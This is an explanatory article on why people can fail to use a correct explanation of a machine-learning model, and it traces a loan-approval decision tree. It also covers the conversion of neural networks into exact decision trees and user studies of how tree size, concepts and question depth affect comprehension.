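# The explanation interface problem: why people can fail to use a correct explanation of an AI model

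## Models, explanations and the interface between them and a reader

Machine learning produces models, which are programs that get their rules from patterns in data rather than from a programmer. Banks use them to score borrowers, and some courts use them to predict who will reoffend. Many of these models have too many parts for anyone to see how they reach their outputs, so researchers build explanations of them. An explanation in this sense is a statement, diagram or simpler model meant to show how a model gets from its inputs to its outputs. Researchers call this field explainable AI or interpretable machine learning.

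Much of the work in that field is about whether an explanation is true of the model. The explanation interface problem is that a reader can learn nothing from an explanation even when it is correct, because it is too long, its form makes the relevant part hard to find, or it relies on concepts the reader lacks. The explanation interface is everything through which a reader receives and explores an explanation: its form, wording and layout, and any controls for getting more information.

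### One application, traced through a tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, following a branch after each result until it reaches a final answer. For example, an imaginary bank approves or refuses loans using the five tests below. Their inputs are similar to those that *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) lists for the credit-rating models of the American company FICO: late payments, debt ratio, the average age of a person's accounts and the number of accounts in good standing.

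| Test | Question | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | More than two late payments in the past two years? | go to test 2 | go to test 3 |
| 2 | Debt payments below 20% of income? | approve | refuse |
| 3 | Debt payments above 40% of income? | go to test 4 | approve |
| 4 | Accounts at least five years old on average? | go to test 5 | refuse |
| 5 | At least four accounts in good standing? | approve | refuse |

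Every test and every final answer is a node of the tree. The final answers are called leaves, and this tree has six. A path is the series of tests leading to one leaf, and the depth of the tree is the number of tests on its longest path, which here is four (tests 1, 3, 4 and 5).

An applicant, Ruth, has one late payment, debt payments that take 45% of her income, and three accounts, all in good standing, with an average age of six years. Her one late payment leads to test 3, her debts to test 4, and the age of her accounts to test 5. At test 5 she has one account too few, so the answer is "refuse".

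Those four results make up a local explanation, one that covers a single output. The whole table is a global explanation, because it covers the model's behaviour on all inputs. The table is also the model itself, so it must be correct.

*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) gives the usual reason for liking trees, which is that any one classification is easy to explain because it depends on a fairly short sequence of decisions. This is a point about local explanations, which leave a lot out. Ruth's path shows that her debts exceed 40% of her income, but not what would have happened at 38%, because that branch lies off her path. The table shows that she would have got the loan at test 3, and nobody would have looked at her accounts.

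### Four conditions

An explanation helps Ruth only if four conditions hold. It must be true of the model (faithfulness). She must be able to get the answer she needs from it in the time she has (access). Her resulting beliefs about the model must be correct. Finally, her decision must be better than the one she would have made without the explanation.

The five-row table is faithful, and most people could find their way through it in a minute or so. A tree of 5,000 nodes in its place would also be faithful, but people probably couldn't find what they needed in it. To learn which changes would get her the loan, Ruth would have to search thousands of leaves. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) contrasts a tree of this size with one of five nodes.

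Even a short explanation can fail to give the reader a correct belief. Lipton points out that people can raise their number of accounts by applying for new ones. Suppose Ruth reads her local explanation, focuses on the last item, opens a fourth account and applies again. The new account has an age of zero, which lowers her average account age from six years to four and a half, and she now fails test 4. The explanation was true and she had no trouble reading it, but her belief about what the model would do next was wrong.

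Correct beliefs about a model do not guarantee good decisions. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) retell the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with a history of asthma. Physicians could read this pattern accurately from the model's graphs. It probably arose because asthma patients had been getting prompt and aggressive treatment. A hospital that understood the model perfectly but took the pattern as medical advice would have given those patients lower priority. To judge whether a model is right, readers need to know something about the world as well as what the model does.

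The explanation interface problem occurs when an explanation is faithful but the reader fails to access it or to form correct beliefs from it. It often leads to bad decisions, but these have many other causes, such as a bad model.

The opposite failure is a false explanation that reads well. Ruth's bank could write to her that it refused the loan because of her record of late payments. The letter would be short and clear but wrong, since her one late payment did her no harm at test 1. Real systems can produce such explanations. Lipton describes a project in which one model chose actions in a game and a second model put the strategy into words. The second model learned from explanations that human players had given, so its training rewarded sounding like a player, and even its plausible explanations might not have matched the first model's reasons. Weld and Bansal report that a system that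 justified its picture labels in fluent English sometimes cited details that were not in the picture.

These two failures call for different checks. Comparing the bank's letter with the tree is enough to show that the letter is wrong, without involving any readers. The 5,000-node tree would pass the same comparison perfectly. To find its flaw, someone has to test what people can do with it.

### DARPA's three-part division

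The idea that the interface is a research problem separate from the model owes much to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In *X-SYS*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026) credit DARPA's explainable AI programme with formalising the distinction. The founding document, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, is a call for proposals that DARPA posted on 10 August 2016. It split the work into three challenges: producing more explainable models, designing the explanation interface, and understanding the psychological requirements for effective explanations. Research began in 2017 and, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), ended in 2021.

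DARPA's intended reader was an end user, someone who depends on a system's output without having built it. Its example was an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a data-analysis program and must decide which activity to investigate further. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the slides for a briefing of prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) listed the questions such a user would have, including "Why not something else?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" A trace of the model's calculations does not obviously answer any of these. DARPA wanted interface designers to consider the user's tasks and mental model (the user's picture of how the system works), and to include a dialogue through which the user could explore an explanation in more detail. It also allowed that a well-designed interface alone might make existing models more explainable.

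DARPA treated the model and the interface as separate concepts but wanted each development team to build both. According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), eleven teams took on this work, and a separate group under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition worked on the psychology. Gunning and Aha also note that early AI systems reasoned in explicit logical steps and could print a trace of them. Much work on explanation built on these traces, but it fell short of what users needed because a summary of a system's inner workings is not yet a sufficient explanation.

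In the programme's evaluation plan, Gunning and Aha list separate measures for the user's satisfaction, mental model and task performance, and for whether the user trusts the system when trust is appropriate. The mental-model measure corresponds to correct belief, and task performance to better decisions. The plan has no separate measure of faithfulness. The closest is "explanation goodness", which checks the explanation's features against a set of criteria. The mental-model measure may partly make up for this, because it includes predicting what the system will do in new situations, and a false explanation should make those predictions worse. But if users predict badly, evaluators cannot tell from the score alone whether the explanation was false or just unreadable.

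### Three ways to question a reader

Lage and colleagues set out three tasks that test a reader's comprehension, meaning the measured ability to answer questions about a model from its explanation. In their experiments people read sets of rules by which an imaginary system recommended food or medicine to aliens, a setting about which nobody could have prior knowledge. The tasks carry over to the loan tree easily:

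- In simulation, the reader works out the output for a given input. An applicant has four late payments and spends 15% of her income on debt. What is the answer? (Approve, by tests 1 and 2.)
- In verification, the reader gets the input and a proposed output and judges whether they fit. The bank refused a man with no late payments, debt payments at 50% of income and accounts averaging three years old. Does the tree give that result? (It does, at test 4.)
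- A counterfactual question is about a change. Ruth had one late payment. Would the outcome have been different with three? (No. She would have gone to test 2, and her debts would have sunk her there.)

For each question, Lage and colleagues recorded the response time in seconds, whether the answer was correct, and the reader's rating of how easy the explanation was to use. Response time is evidence about access, and accuracy is evidence about correct belief. The rating measures perceived ease, which may or may not correlate with the other two measures.

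*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes simulation as reproducing a model's output within a reasonable margin of error and a reasonable time, and notes that no specific protocol exists for measuring it. That study used multiple-choice questions, while an earlier one measured how far people's estimates were from the true output. The choice of measure affects the scores. The loan tree has only two outputs, so a reader who guesses at random will get about half the simulation questions right. A careful tester would therefore also ask which leaf the applicant reaches.

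Weld and Bansal think counterfactual questions are a better criterion of intelligibility than simulation. Anyone who can simulate a model can also predict the effect of a change, by simulating twice, but the reverse does not hold. Their example is a model that judges whether a passage is positive or negative by adding up a weight for each word. Nobody would add up thousands of weights by hand, but a reader can look up one word's weight and see which way removing the word would push the result.

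A big decision tree has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A reader can simulate it by following a single path and ignoring the rest. A counterfactual question may require reading a branch they have never looked at, and "what would get me approved?" can require reading all of them.

### Lipton's case against the readable tree

DARPA gave decision trees as its example of the most explainable kind of model. Gunning's slides put them at the high-explainability end of a chart, labeled "notional", that plotted accuracy against explainability. In the same year, Lipton denied that any family of models deserves that position.

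His argument starts from the strictest sense of transparency, in which a person can contemplate the entire model at once. One way to make this precise is to require that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind a prediction. What counts as reasonable time is subjective, but he writes that human capacities are limited enough for the disagreement to span only "several orders of magnitude". On any such standard, transparency depends on a model's size rather than its type. Linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are therefore not intrinsically interpretable, and a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network, which passes numbers through layers of weighted sums.

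Lipton adds that the total number of nodes in a tree may grow much faster than the length of a path from the top to a leaf. Each extra level can double the number of leaves while adding just one test to a path. The standard can therefore apply to the size of the whole model or to the work behind a single prediction, and a tree can do badly on the first and well on the second. A well-balanced tree of 5,000 nodes needs only about a dozen tests for any one applicant. A neural network with four inputs, three hidden units and one output has 19 parameters, so a patient person could work through all of it by hand. The network is much smaller as a whole, but the tree may still be quicker for a reader who wants a single output.

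Lipton separates simulation from a second kind of transparency, in which each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, such as a tree node that picks out patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Hidden units seldom have such descriptions, so someone could calculate the little network's output correctly and still be unable to say in words why the loan was refused. Lipton's claim is therefore best read as a claim about size, and he supports it with an argument rather than an experiment on readers. Lage and colleagues, who ran experiments, wrote that it was not clear whether designers should worry more about the number of nodes or the average length of the paths.

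Later work seems to accept Lipton's narrower point. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) warns that simplicity is not enough, because a person could not work out the decision by thought alone from a very large number of simple rules. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's categories and keeps decision trees readable by limiting their maximum depth. Anyone who is free to choose the model can do this, but a tree that has to reproduce another model exactly, such as a neural network, must be as deep as that model requires.

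## How an exact decision tree becomes too large to read

Many neural networks can be converted into a decision tree that gives the same output for every input. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to construct the tree. The tree is faithful to the network, so if people cannot use it as an explanation, the cause must be something other than inaccuracy.

### From hidden units to yes/no tests

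Each unit in a neural network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. Hidden units are the ones between the input and the output. One popular activation function, ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU unit therefore has two states, on when its sum is positive and off otherwise.

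Suppose the imaginary bank replaces its loan table with a very small network. The network uses only two inputs, the number of late payments (L) and debt payments as a percentage of income (D), and it has two hidden units:

- Unit A calculates 10L + D − 50.
- Unit B calculates D − 5L − 20.

The final score is 24 − 2A − B, where A and B are the two units' outputs. The bank approves anyone with a positive score. Ruth's one late payment and 45% debt ratio give sums of 5 and 20. Both units are on, so they output these sums, and her score is 24 − 10 − 20 = −6. The bank refuses her.

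Converting the network means working through each combination of on and off units. An off unit contributes zero and an on unit contributes its sum, so each combination gives one linear formula for the score.

| Is 10L + D above 50? (unit A) | Is D − 5L above 20? (unit B) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | 24 |
| yes | no | 124 − 20L − 2D |
| no | yes | 44 + 5L − D |
| yes | yes | 144 − 15L − 3D |

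This is a decision tree of depth two. Each of its four leaves holds a formula instead of a fixed answer. Both answers are yes for Ruth, so her leaf gives 144 − 15 − 135 = −6, the same score as before.

At this size the conversion is useful. In the third row, late payments have a plus sign, so they raise the score. An applicant with debt payments at 30% scores 14 with a clean record and 19 with one late payment. The bank would surely want to know this, and it is harder to spot in the original weights.

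A second layer works the same way, except that its tests vary from branch to branch. Suppose a further unit C takes the outputs of the first two and calculates 40 − A − B. On the branch where both are on, the result is 110 − 5L − 2D, so the test for C is whether 5L + 2D is below 110. On the branch where both are off, the result is 40 for every applicant, so C is always on. Every test still compares a weighted sum of the original inputs with a threshold, however deep the layer.

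For a network with two hidden layers, leaving the constants aside, the calculation is

W₂ S₂ W₁ S₁ W₀ x

where x is the list of inputs, each W holds the weights between two layers, and each S has a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Once S₁ and S₂ are fixed, everything to the left of x multiplies out to a single set of weights on the inputs. Those are the weights in the leaf.

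Each unit adds one level of tests, so the full tree for d two-state units has depth d and 2^d leaves. In *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, Villani and McBurney (2023) later proved formally that an exact tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network (one in which information flows only from input towards output). They add that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge.

### Removing the impossible branches

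Aytekin demonstrates the conversion on a network fitted to the curve y = x². The network has four two-state units, so the tree has 16 leaves. The units use a "leaky" ReLU, which shrinks a negative sum instead of replacing it with zero. Each unit's two states are therefore two slopes, but the conversion is the same.

This network has one input, so every test amounts to checking whether x is above or below some number, and many combinations of answers are impossible. If x is already known to be below −1, a later test of whether x is below 0.5 can only come out yes, so no input can reach the "no" branch. Removing these unreachable branches reduces the tree from 16 leaves to 5, and the smaller tree still matches the network for every input. It is also easy to read, because each value of x falls into one of five ranges and each range has its own straight line. Together the lines approximate the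 curve.

Aytekin also converts a network that separates two half-moons of points on a plane, and he notes in his abstract that trees can save some computation for small networks. But if the first layer alone has 64 units, he writes, the tree has at least 2^64 branches, or about 18 quintillion. Reading them at one per second would take more than 500 billion years.

The number of impossible branches depends heavily on the number of inputs. With one input, the 64 first-layer tests are cut points on a line and divide it into at most 65 intervals. With two inputs, they are straight cuts across a plane and divide it into at most 2,081 regions. Both numbers are far smaller than 2^64. But by the same standard result in geometry, with 54 inputs all but about two in a billion of the 2^64 combinations can be possible. The tree for y = x² shrinks so much because it has only one input, and trees with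 more inputs may shrink far less.

### The argument from equivalence to readability

In the first version of his abstract, from 11 October 2022, Aytekin wrote that the equivalence made it "obsolete" to view neural networks as black boxes, meaning models whose workings nobody can follow. The third version, from two weeks later, says only that the work "paves the way to tackle their black-box nature". The following year, Villani and McBurney went further and wrote that computing the tree "allows us to fully comprehend the global behaviour of the network".

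The argument behind such claims seems to be this:

1. Decision trees are readable.
2. Every neural network of this kind is equivalent to a decision tree.
3. So every neural network of this kind is readable.

The equivalence has been proved, but a decision tree must be small to be readable, for the reasons Lipton gave. A tree whose leaves double with every hidden unit soon becomes too large to read.

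A tree's tests also have to mean something to the reader. Lipton's blood-pressure node and the questions in the bank's original table each concern one familiar quantity. A tree converted from a network has tests like "is 10L + D above 50?" With two inputs, a reader might still think of this as a measure of overall financial strain. A test that combines 54 inputs, each with its own positive or negative weight, usually has no such description, and the weights change from one branch to the next.

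The argument uses "decision tree" in two senses. The first is a small tree with meaningful tests, which people can read, but few useful networks are equivalent to one. All the networks are equivalent to decision trees only in the second sense, which allows any size and any tests, and nobody has reason to think that such trees are readable in general.

Any program with a finite number of possible inputs is equivalent to a table that lists the output for each input. Anyone can read a row of a table, so the same mistaken reasoning would make every such program readable, however obscure. The reverse argument is at least as convincing as the original: people cannot read large neural networks, some decision trees are equivalent to large neural networks, so people cannot read those trees.

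Because the tree is equivalent to the network, the path an input takes through the tree and the formula at the end of that path describe exactly what the network computes for that input. Most explanations of neural networks can't guarantee this. Whether readers can use the tree depends on how far someone can shrink it.

### Keeping only the branches that data reach

No real applicant will ever reach most of the full tree's branches, so one way to shrink the tree is to leave them out. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, using an algorithm called RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation). RENTT runs a supplied dataset through the network, records which on/off patterns occur, and builds only the branches for those patterns.

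They converted nine networks, and each pruned tree performed exactly as well as its network on the data. The table lists five of them, with the size of each full tree calculated from the number of hidden units in its network.

| What the network learned | Hidden units | Leaves in the full tree | Nodes after pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute value of a number | 12 | 4,096 | 39 |
| A linear formula with three inputs | 12 | 4,096 | 48 |
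| House prices in California | 12 | 4,096 | 159 |
| Acceptability of cars | 12 | 4,096 | 398 |
| Type of forest on a plot of land | 96 | about 8 × 10^28 | 7,638,684 |

Pruning removes a lot, but even the smallest trees are large for what they describe. Finding an absolute value takes one test (is the number negative?), and a linear formula takes none. The exact trees have 39 and 48 nodes because they reproduce every division that the network makes among its inputs, including those that barely affect the answer. These counts somewhat overstate how much a person has to read. Twelve units produce twelve levels of tests, so some tests in the 39-node tree must have only one surviving branch, and a tidier version could omit them.

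The forest network is more realistic, though still tiny by current standards. It predicts which of seven types of forest covers a plot in the Rocky Mountains, using 54 inputs such as elevation and soil type. Its pruned tree has about 13 nodes for each of the 581,012 plots in the data. Reading the whole tree would take longer than reading the raw data, so the tree doesn't work as a global explanation.

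Following one path through the forest tree takes almost as much work as running the original network by hand. The path has 96 tests, each a weighted sum of 54 inputs, followed by a formula for each of the seven types. That requires about 5,600 multiplications, compared with about 5,700 for the network. This nearly eliminates the usual advantage of a large tree, which is that explaining a single prediction requires only one path. A reader could skip the tests with only one surviving branch, but would then be assuming that the new plot behaves like those already in the data.

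### Running times

Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with an exact method that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2020. The older method's running time grew with roughly the 19th power of the number of hidden units, while RENTT's grew with a power between 1.3 and 1.5. Extrapolating to 10,000 hidden units gives a running time of 3 to 30 minutes for RENTT and around 6 × 10^49 years for the older method. At that size, RENTT would also need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory, and the workstation used in the experiments had 96 gigabytes.

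Nobody ran either method at that size. The trend lines come from small networks and from data sets of 150, 768 and 1,728 records. RENTT keeps a branch only if at least one record reaches it, so its tree can never have more leaves than there are records. With 150 records, the tree stays small and the conversion quick almost regardless of the network. The forest tree, built from more than half a million records, is probably a better guide to what happens when both the network and the data are large. These times also cover only building the tree, and a tree that a computer builds in three minutes can still be far too large for a person to read.

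### Where the pruned tree is exact

Aytekin removed only branches that no input could reach, so his five-leaf tree is exact for every input. RENTT removes branches that none of the supplied records reached, so its trees are exact for those records, which in the experiments were the training and test data. But a new input can produce an on/off pattern that none of those records produced, and then the tree has no path for it.

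Monke and colleagues acknowledge that some inputs may have no path through the tree. The program could add a missing path when an input needs it, but someone would have to keep the original network to supply the weights. Alternatively, RENTT could remove only impossible patterns, which would make the tree exact for all inputs but take much more time and memory. At a bank, the applicants without a path would tend to be unusual, and they may well be the people most likely to question a decision.

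Exactness also depends on the activation function. Aytekin claims in the abstract that the equivalence is exact for any activation function, but Monke and colleagues claim this only for functions made of straight pieces, like ReLU. Smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh have to be approximated with straight pieces, and closer approximations use more pieces, which makes the tree grow rapidly. With three pieces per unit instead of two, the full tree for 12 hidden units goes from 4,096 leaves to 531,441.

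### What users get to see

Monke and colleagues call RENTT's trees "too complex to understand" because every test combines several inputs, so they show users feature importance instead of the tree. Each feature, or input variable, gets two numbers from the formula in the relevant leaf. The feature effect is the input's weight, which is how much the output changes when the input goes up by one. The feature contribution is that weight multiplied by the input's value.

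Ruth's leaf in the small bank network was 144 − 15L − 3D. Her late payments have an effect of −15 and a contribution of −15, and her debts have an effect of −3 and a contribution of −135. This explanation is short and exact, and she can see at once that her debts account for most of the points she lost. It is also fast to compute. Monke and colleagues report 0.02 to 0.04 seconds for their local explanations, compared with tens to hundreds of seconds for common approximate methods.

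It can still mislead her. Suppose Ruth sees that her late payment lowers her score by 15 points and waits for it to drop off her record. She expects her score to rise from −6 to 9, which would get her the loan. But without the late payment, unit A switches off and she moves to a different leaf, where the formula is 44 + 5L − D. Her new score is −1, and the bank refuses her again. The −15 was correct for her leaf but didn't show her where the leaf ended. She could have seen this in the full four-row tree. Monke and colleagues say their trees could provide counterfactual explanations and show how close an input is to the edge of its region, but they leave both for future work.

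Averaging over the whole tree can also hide effects that cancel out. RENTT's global feature effect is the average of the effects in all regions. For the absolute value function, the effect is −1 on one side of zero and 1 on the other. With one region on each side, the average is zero, as if the input made no difference. The global feature contribution avoids this by averaging sizes and ignoring signs, but it doesn't show that the input pushes the output in both directions.

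The exact trees may be most useful for checking other explanations, which doesn't require a person to read them. Monke and colleagues compared the exact input importances with estimates from LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that test how a model responds to altered inputs. On the real data sets, the relative errors were above 150% and in some cases above 10,000%. Some of the difference arises because each method defines importance relative to a different baseline. On the absolute value function, SHAP agreed with the exact answer once they corrected for the baseline.

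Monke and colleagues say in their conclusion that the conversion makes a network's decisions more understandable. Any improvement would have to come from the list of importances, since they have already said that the tree is too complex. They did not test the list on readers either, and they suggest a user study to find out whether its theoretical soundness benefits anyone.

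## What makes an explanation slow or hard to use

A tree of seven million nodes is obviously too large to read. But a designer may have to decide whether 40 nodes are too many, or whether ten long rules are worse than twenty short ones, and intuition is a poor guide to such questions. Several research groups have varied the size and structure of explanations and measured how well people used them.

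### Working memory and the size of a tree

Working memory, where people hold information while using it, may limit how large an explanation they can use. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items there at once, and later estimates, notably Nelson Cowan's, are lower. These estimates don't by themselves show that a readable tree can have only about seven nodes.

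Readers do not have to memorise the tree, because it stays in front of them on the page or screen. Someone tracing Ruth's application through the loan table needs to remember only which test comes next, and can look up the rest. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) mentions that beginners learned to keep the mouse pointer on the current node while they looked up the value it asked for. The trees in that study had between 4 and 20 nodes, and people who used them to classify an animal were right 97.6% of the time.

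Miller's items also have no fixed size. Lage and colleagues give the example of the string CIAFBINSA, which is nine letters unless the reader knows the American agencies and sees three items (CIA, FBI, NSA). Similarly, a node that tests whether diastolic blood pressure is over 150 may be one item for a nurse and several for a patient, even though the node count is the same for both.

Working memory matters when a question makes readers keep intermediate results in mind. To list every change that would get Ruth her loan, a reader must search several branches and remember what each one requires. The load on memory therefore depends on the question, the layout and the reader's knowledge as well as the size of the tree. Lage and colleagues accept that some capacity limit probably applies to explanations, but they think only experiments can show when an explanation is too long.

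### Timing readers on invented rules

The researchers' own experiments, about the food and medicine of imaginary aliens, used explanations called decision sets. A decision set is a list of rules, each with conditions on the left and outputs on the right. For example, if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm, then it wants dairy or vegetables. The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could change one property of the explanations at a time.

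They ran six experiments, testing three kinds of complexity in both the food and the medicine setting:

- For length, they used 2, 5 or 10 rules, with 2 or 5 terms in each rule's output.
- For new concepts, they used 1, 3 or 5 groups of conditions that recurred in the rules. They called these cognitive chunks, and either gave each one a name and a definition on a separate line or wrote it out in full wherever it occurred.
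- For repetition, they made the conditions that applied to the alien appear 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the rules.

An explanation can define a concept separately or write the concept's conditions into the rule. For example, a bank could define "overstretched" as having debt payments above 40% of income or more than two late payments, and then use the rule "refuse applicants who are overstretched and whose accounts are under five years old". If the bank instead replaced "overstretched" with those two conditions, the rule would be longer, but readers would have no definition to look up.

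Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people, 150 for each of six experiments, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They analysed only the 367 who answered all three practice questions correctly in at least one of two rounds and never spent more than five minutes on a single question. The time limit excluded six people. They thought a substantial share of those who failed the practice questions were rushing to get paid. Even so, the results describe people who could already follow logical rules, and the effects on everyone else might be larger.

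The table gives the estimated change in response time, counting only correct answers.

| Change to the explanation | Food | Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more rule | +1.0 seconds | +1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each output | +1.6 seconds | +2.4 seconds |
| One more concept | +5.9 seconds | +6.0 seconds |
| Concepts written out in place instead of named separately | −7.9 seconds | −13.0 seconds |
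| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | +0.9 seconds | +1.9 seconds |

Both results about concepts were statistically significant in both settings, and repetition was significant in neither. Length was significant in only one setting. In the text, Lage and colleagues write that it was food, but the p-values in their table indicate medicine. The later conference version, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), has the same mismatch. Each time the text singles out one setting for a result, the table indicates the other, so one of the two probably has the labels swapped. The estimates for length are similar in both settings, so this makes little practical difference.

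An extra concept appears to slow readers about six times as much as an extra rule, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The researchers designed the concept questions so that readers had to work through every concept, whereas readers could often see that an extra rule did not apply and skip it. Part of the difference may therefore come from whether readers could ignore the added material. The figure of one second per rule also comes from lists of at most ten rules, so it may not hold for hundreds.

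The evidence on repetition is also weaker than it looks. Lage and colleagues conclude that repetition has relatively little effect, and suggest that researchers who try to minimise the overlap between rules should pay more attention to length and new concepts. But the estimated effect of one repetition is about the same as that of one rule. The estimate is less certain, and the experiments tested only two to five appearances, so they do not rule out a modest negative effect.

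### Why naming a concept slowed people down

Readers in a study by Lage and colleagues were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out concepts in full than when they used names defined separately. The researchers had expected names to help, which seemed plausible because names shorten each rule and break complicated reasoning into small steps. They suggest that separate definitions made the explanation harder to scan, or that people would rather resolve one long line than two short ones. They also suggest that highlighting the relevant terms might remove the effect.

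Two features of the experiment may have made names look less useful than they usually are. Each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, so readers had to learn its definition but had few chances to benefit from it. The concepts were also new to them. In Miller's account, "FBI" saves memory because the reader already knows it, whereas a definition the reader has just learned is one more thing to remember. Lage and colleagues call for further experiments with concepts that are more familiar or appear more often.

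### Speed, accuracy and the harder question

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but participants could make up for a harder explanation by taking longer. The researchers told them to put accuracy first and speed second, and set no general time limit. The result therefore doesn't show that people can use complicated explanations as reliably as simple ones. In pilot studies, accuracy fell a lot when the researchers asked people to answer quickly or within a time limit. A loan officer with a queue of customers may work under conditions closer to those of the pilot studies than those of the main experiments.

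In the length experiments, people did worse on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, even though the counterfactual questions had only two possible answers. The odds of a correct answer were about a quarter as high in one setting and less than a fifth as high in the other. Correct answers to counterfactual questions also took 14 to 21 seconds longer. Lage and colleagues think people probably simulated the original case first and then worked out the effect of the change.

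Participants' ratings of difficulty mostly followed their response times. But participants received a fixed payment, so slow questions lowered their hourly pay, and they may have disliked those questions for that reason. Asking people how hard an explanation is would be easier than timing them, but it may not be a reliable substitute.

### How far down the tree the answer lies

Lage and colleagues left open whether designers of decision trees should worry more about the number of nodes or the length of the paths. Piltaver and colleagues had already run a relevant experiment with trees that sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and reptiles. They varied the number of leaves from 3 to 11 and the number of branches at each node from 2 to 4. They also recorded question depth, their term for the depth of the deepest leaf a reader needs to answer the question.

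The participants were data-mining experts, students and other computer specialists. Of the 69 people who answered the classification questions, 52 finished the whole survey.

| Task | What the reader had to do | Correct answers | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classify | Find an animal's class | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Explain | Say which properties would have to change for the animal to fall into another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
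| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a general statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Discover | Find a property that is unusual within a class | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

The explanation task is a kind of counterfactual question, and here too people found it harder than simulation. They took longer on it partly because answering required more mouse clicks, but the extra clicks would not explain why they also made more mistakes.

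Question depth, or how far down the tree the answer lies, had the strongest influence on response time and perceived difficulty. In the classification task, the researchers compared shallower and deeper questions on trees with the same number of leaves and branches. Deeper questions took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons and were rated significantly harder in 16. Extra leaves mattered less, and had little effect when the answer was near the top of the tree. They mattered relatively more in the validation and discovery tasks, where readers had to look at more of the tree.

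When people rated whole trees, the number of leaves was the best predictor of their ratings. Across eleven trees, it correlated at 0.97 with the average rating, compared with 0.57 for tree depth. Participants saw little difference between two nine-leaf trees, even though one was twice as deep as the other. So the answer to the question about nodes and paths depends on the reader's task. Ruth mainly needs a short path to check her own result, while an inspector looking for odd patterns in the bank's lending needs a small tree.

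Piltaver and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that the most important information and the most common cases should be near the top. They propose measures of comprehensibility that reward this. One is a weighted sum of the depths of the leaves,

c₁ = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

where d is the depth of a leaf and w is its weight. If each weight is the share of cases that end at that leaf, c₁ is the average number of tests per case. The second measure also takes into account how many branches a reader has to choose between at each node along the way.

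With equal weights, the two measures had correlations of 0.74 and 0.90 with people's ratings. Weighting the second by the share of cases raised its correlation to 0.94, still below the 0.97 for counting leaves. An average can also hide bad cases. If 99% of applicants get an answer after two tests and the other 1% need 40, the average is only 2.4 tests, but the tree is of little use to the 1%.

Some obstacles were unrelated to the size of the tree. Participants took longer and made more mistakes when checking negated statements than positive ones, and this effect was larger than that of question depth, leaves or branches. They also had a strong preference for trees with meaningful labels over trees with meaningless ones, nearly as strong as their preference for a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10.

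Experience helped most with discovery, the hardest task. Experts got 89% of the discovery questions right and students 64%, while the two groups did equally well at validation. A tree that its developers find easy may therefore be too hard for its intended readers, and the developers may not notice if they test it only on simple questions. Piltaver and colleagues warn against generalising to large trees, since none of theirs had more than 11 leaves.

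A decision tree with more rules can teach people more, but too many rules overload them. In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024) used decision trees to train people to recognise cases of suspected cancer that needed further tests. Characteristics of the trees correlated with how well people understood them, and the researchers built a model to predict comprehension and choose the most suitable tree. In further experiments with data on Crohn's disease, they report significant improvements in both understanding and classification. This method is more direct than setting a maximum number of nodes, but it requires data from readers before anyone can choose a tree.

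### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

In all these experiments, the explanation contained everything the reader needed to answer correctly. People who work with a real model also have to notice when its output is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people notice in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model.

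The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some people saw a version with two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) and others saw a version with eight. Some saw the numbers inside the model, and for others it was a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed, and both versions predicted the same prices, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

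In the first experiment, each person practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve more. For each of these, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the real price. The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high.

People who saw the inside of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but this did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, they did not follow the model significantly more closely, although doing so would have helped because the model was generally more accurate than people's own estimates. On unusual apartments, people who could see inside the model corrected its mistakes less than those with a black box.

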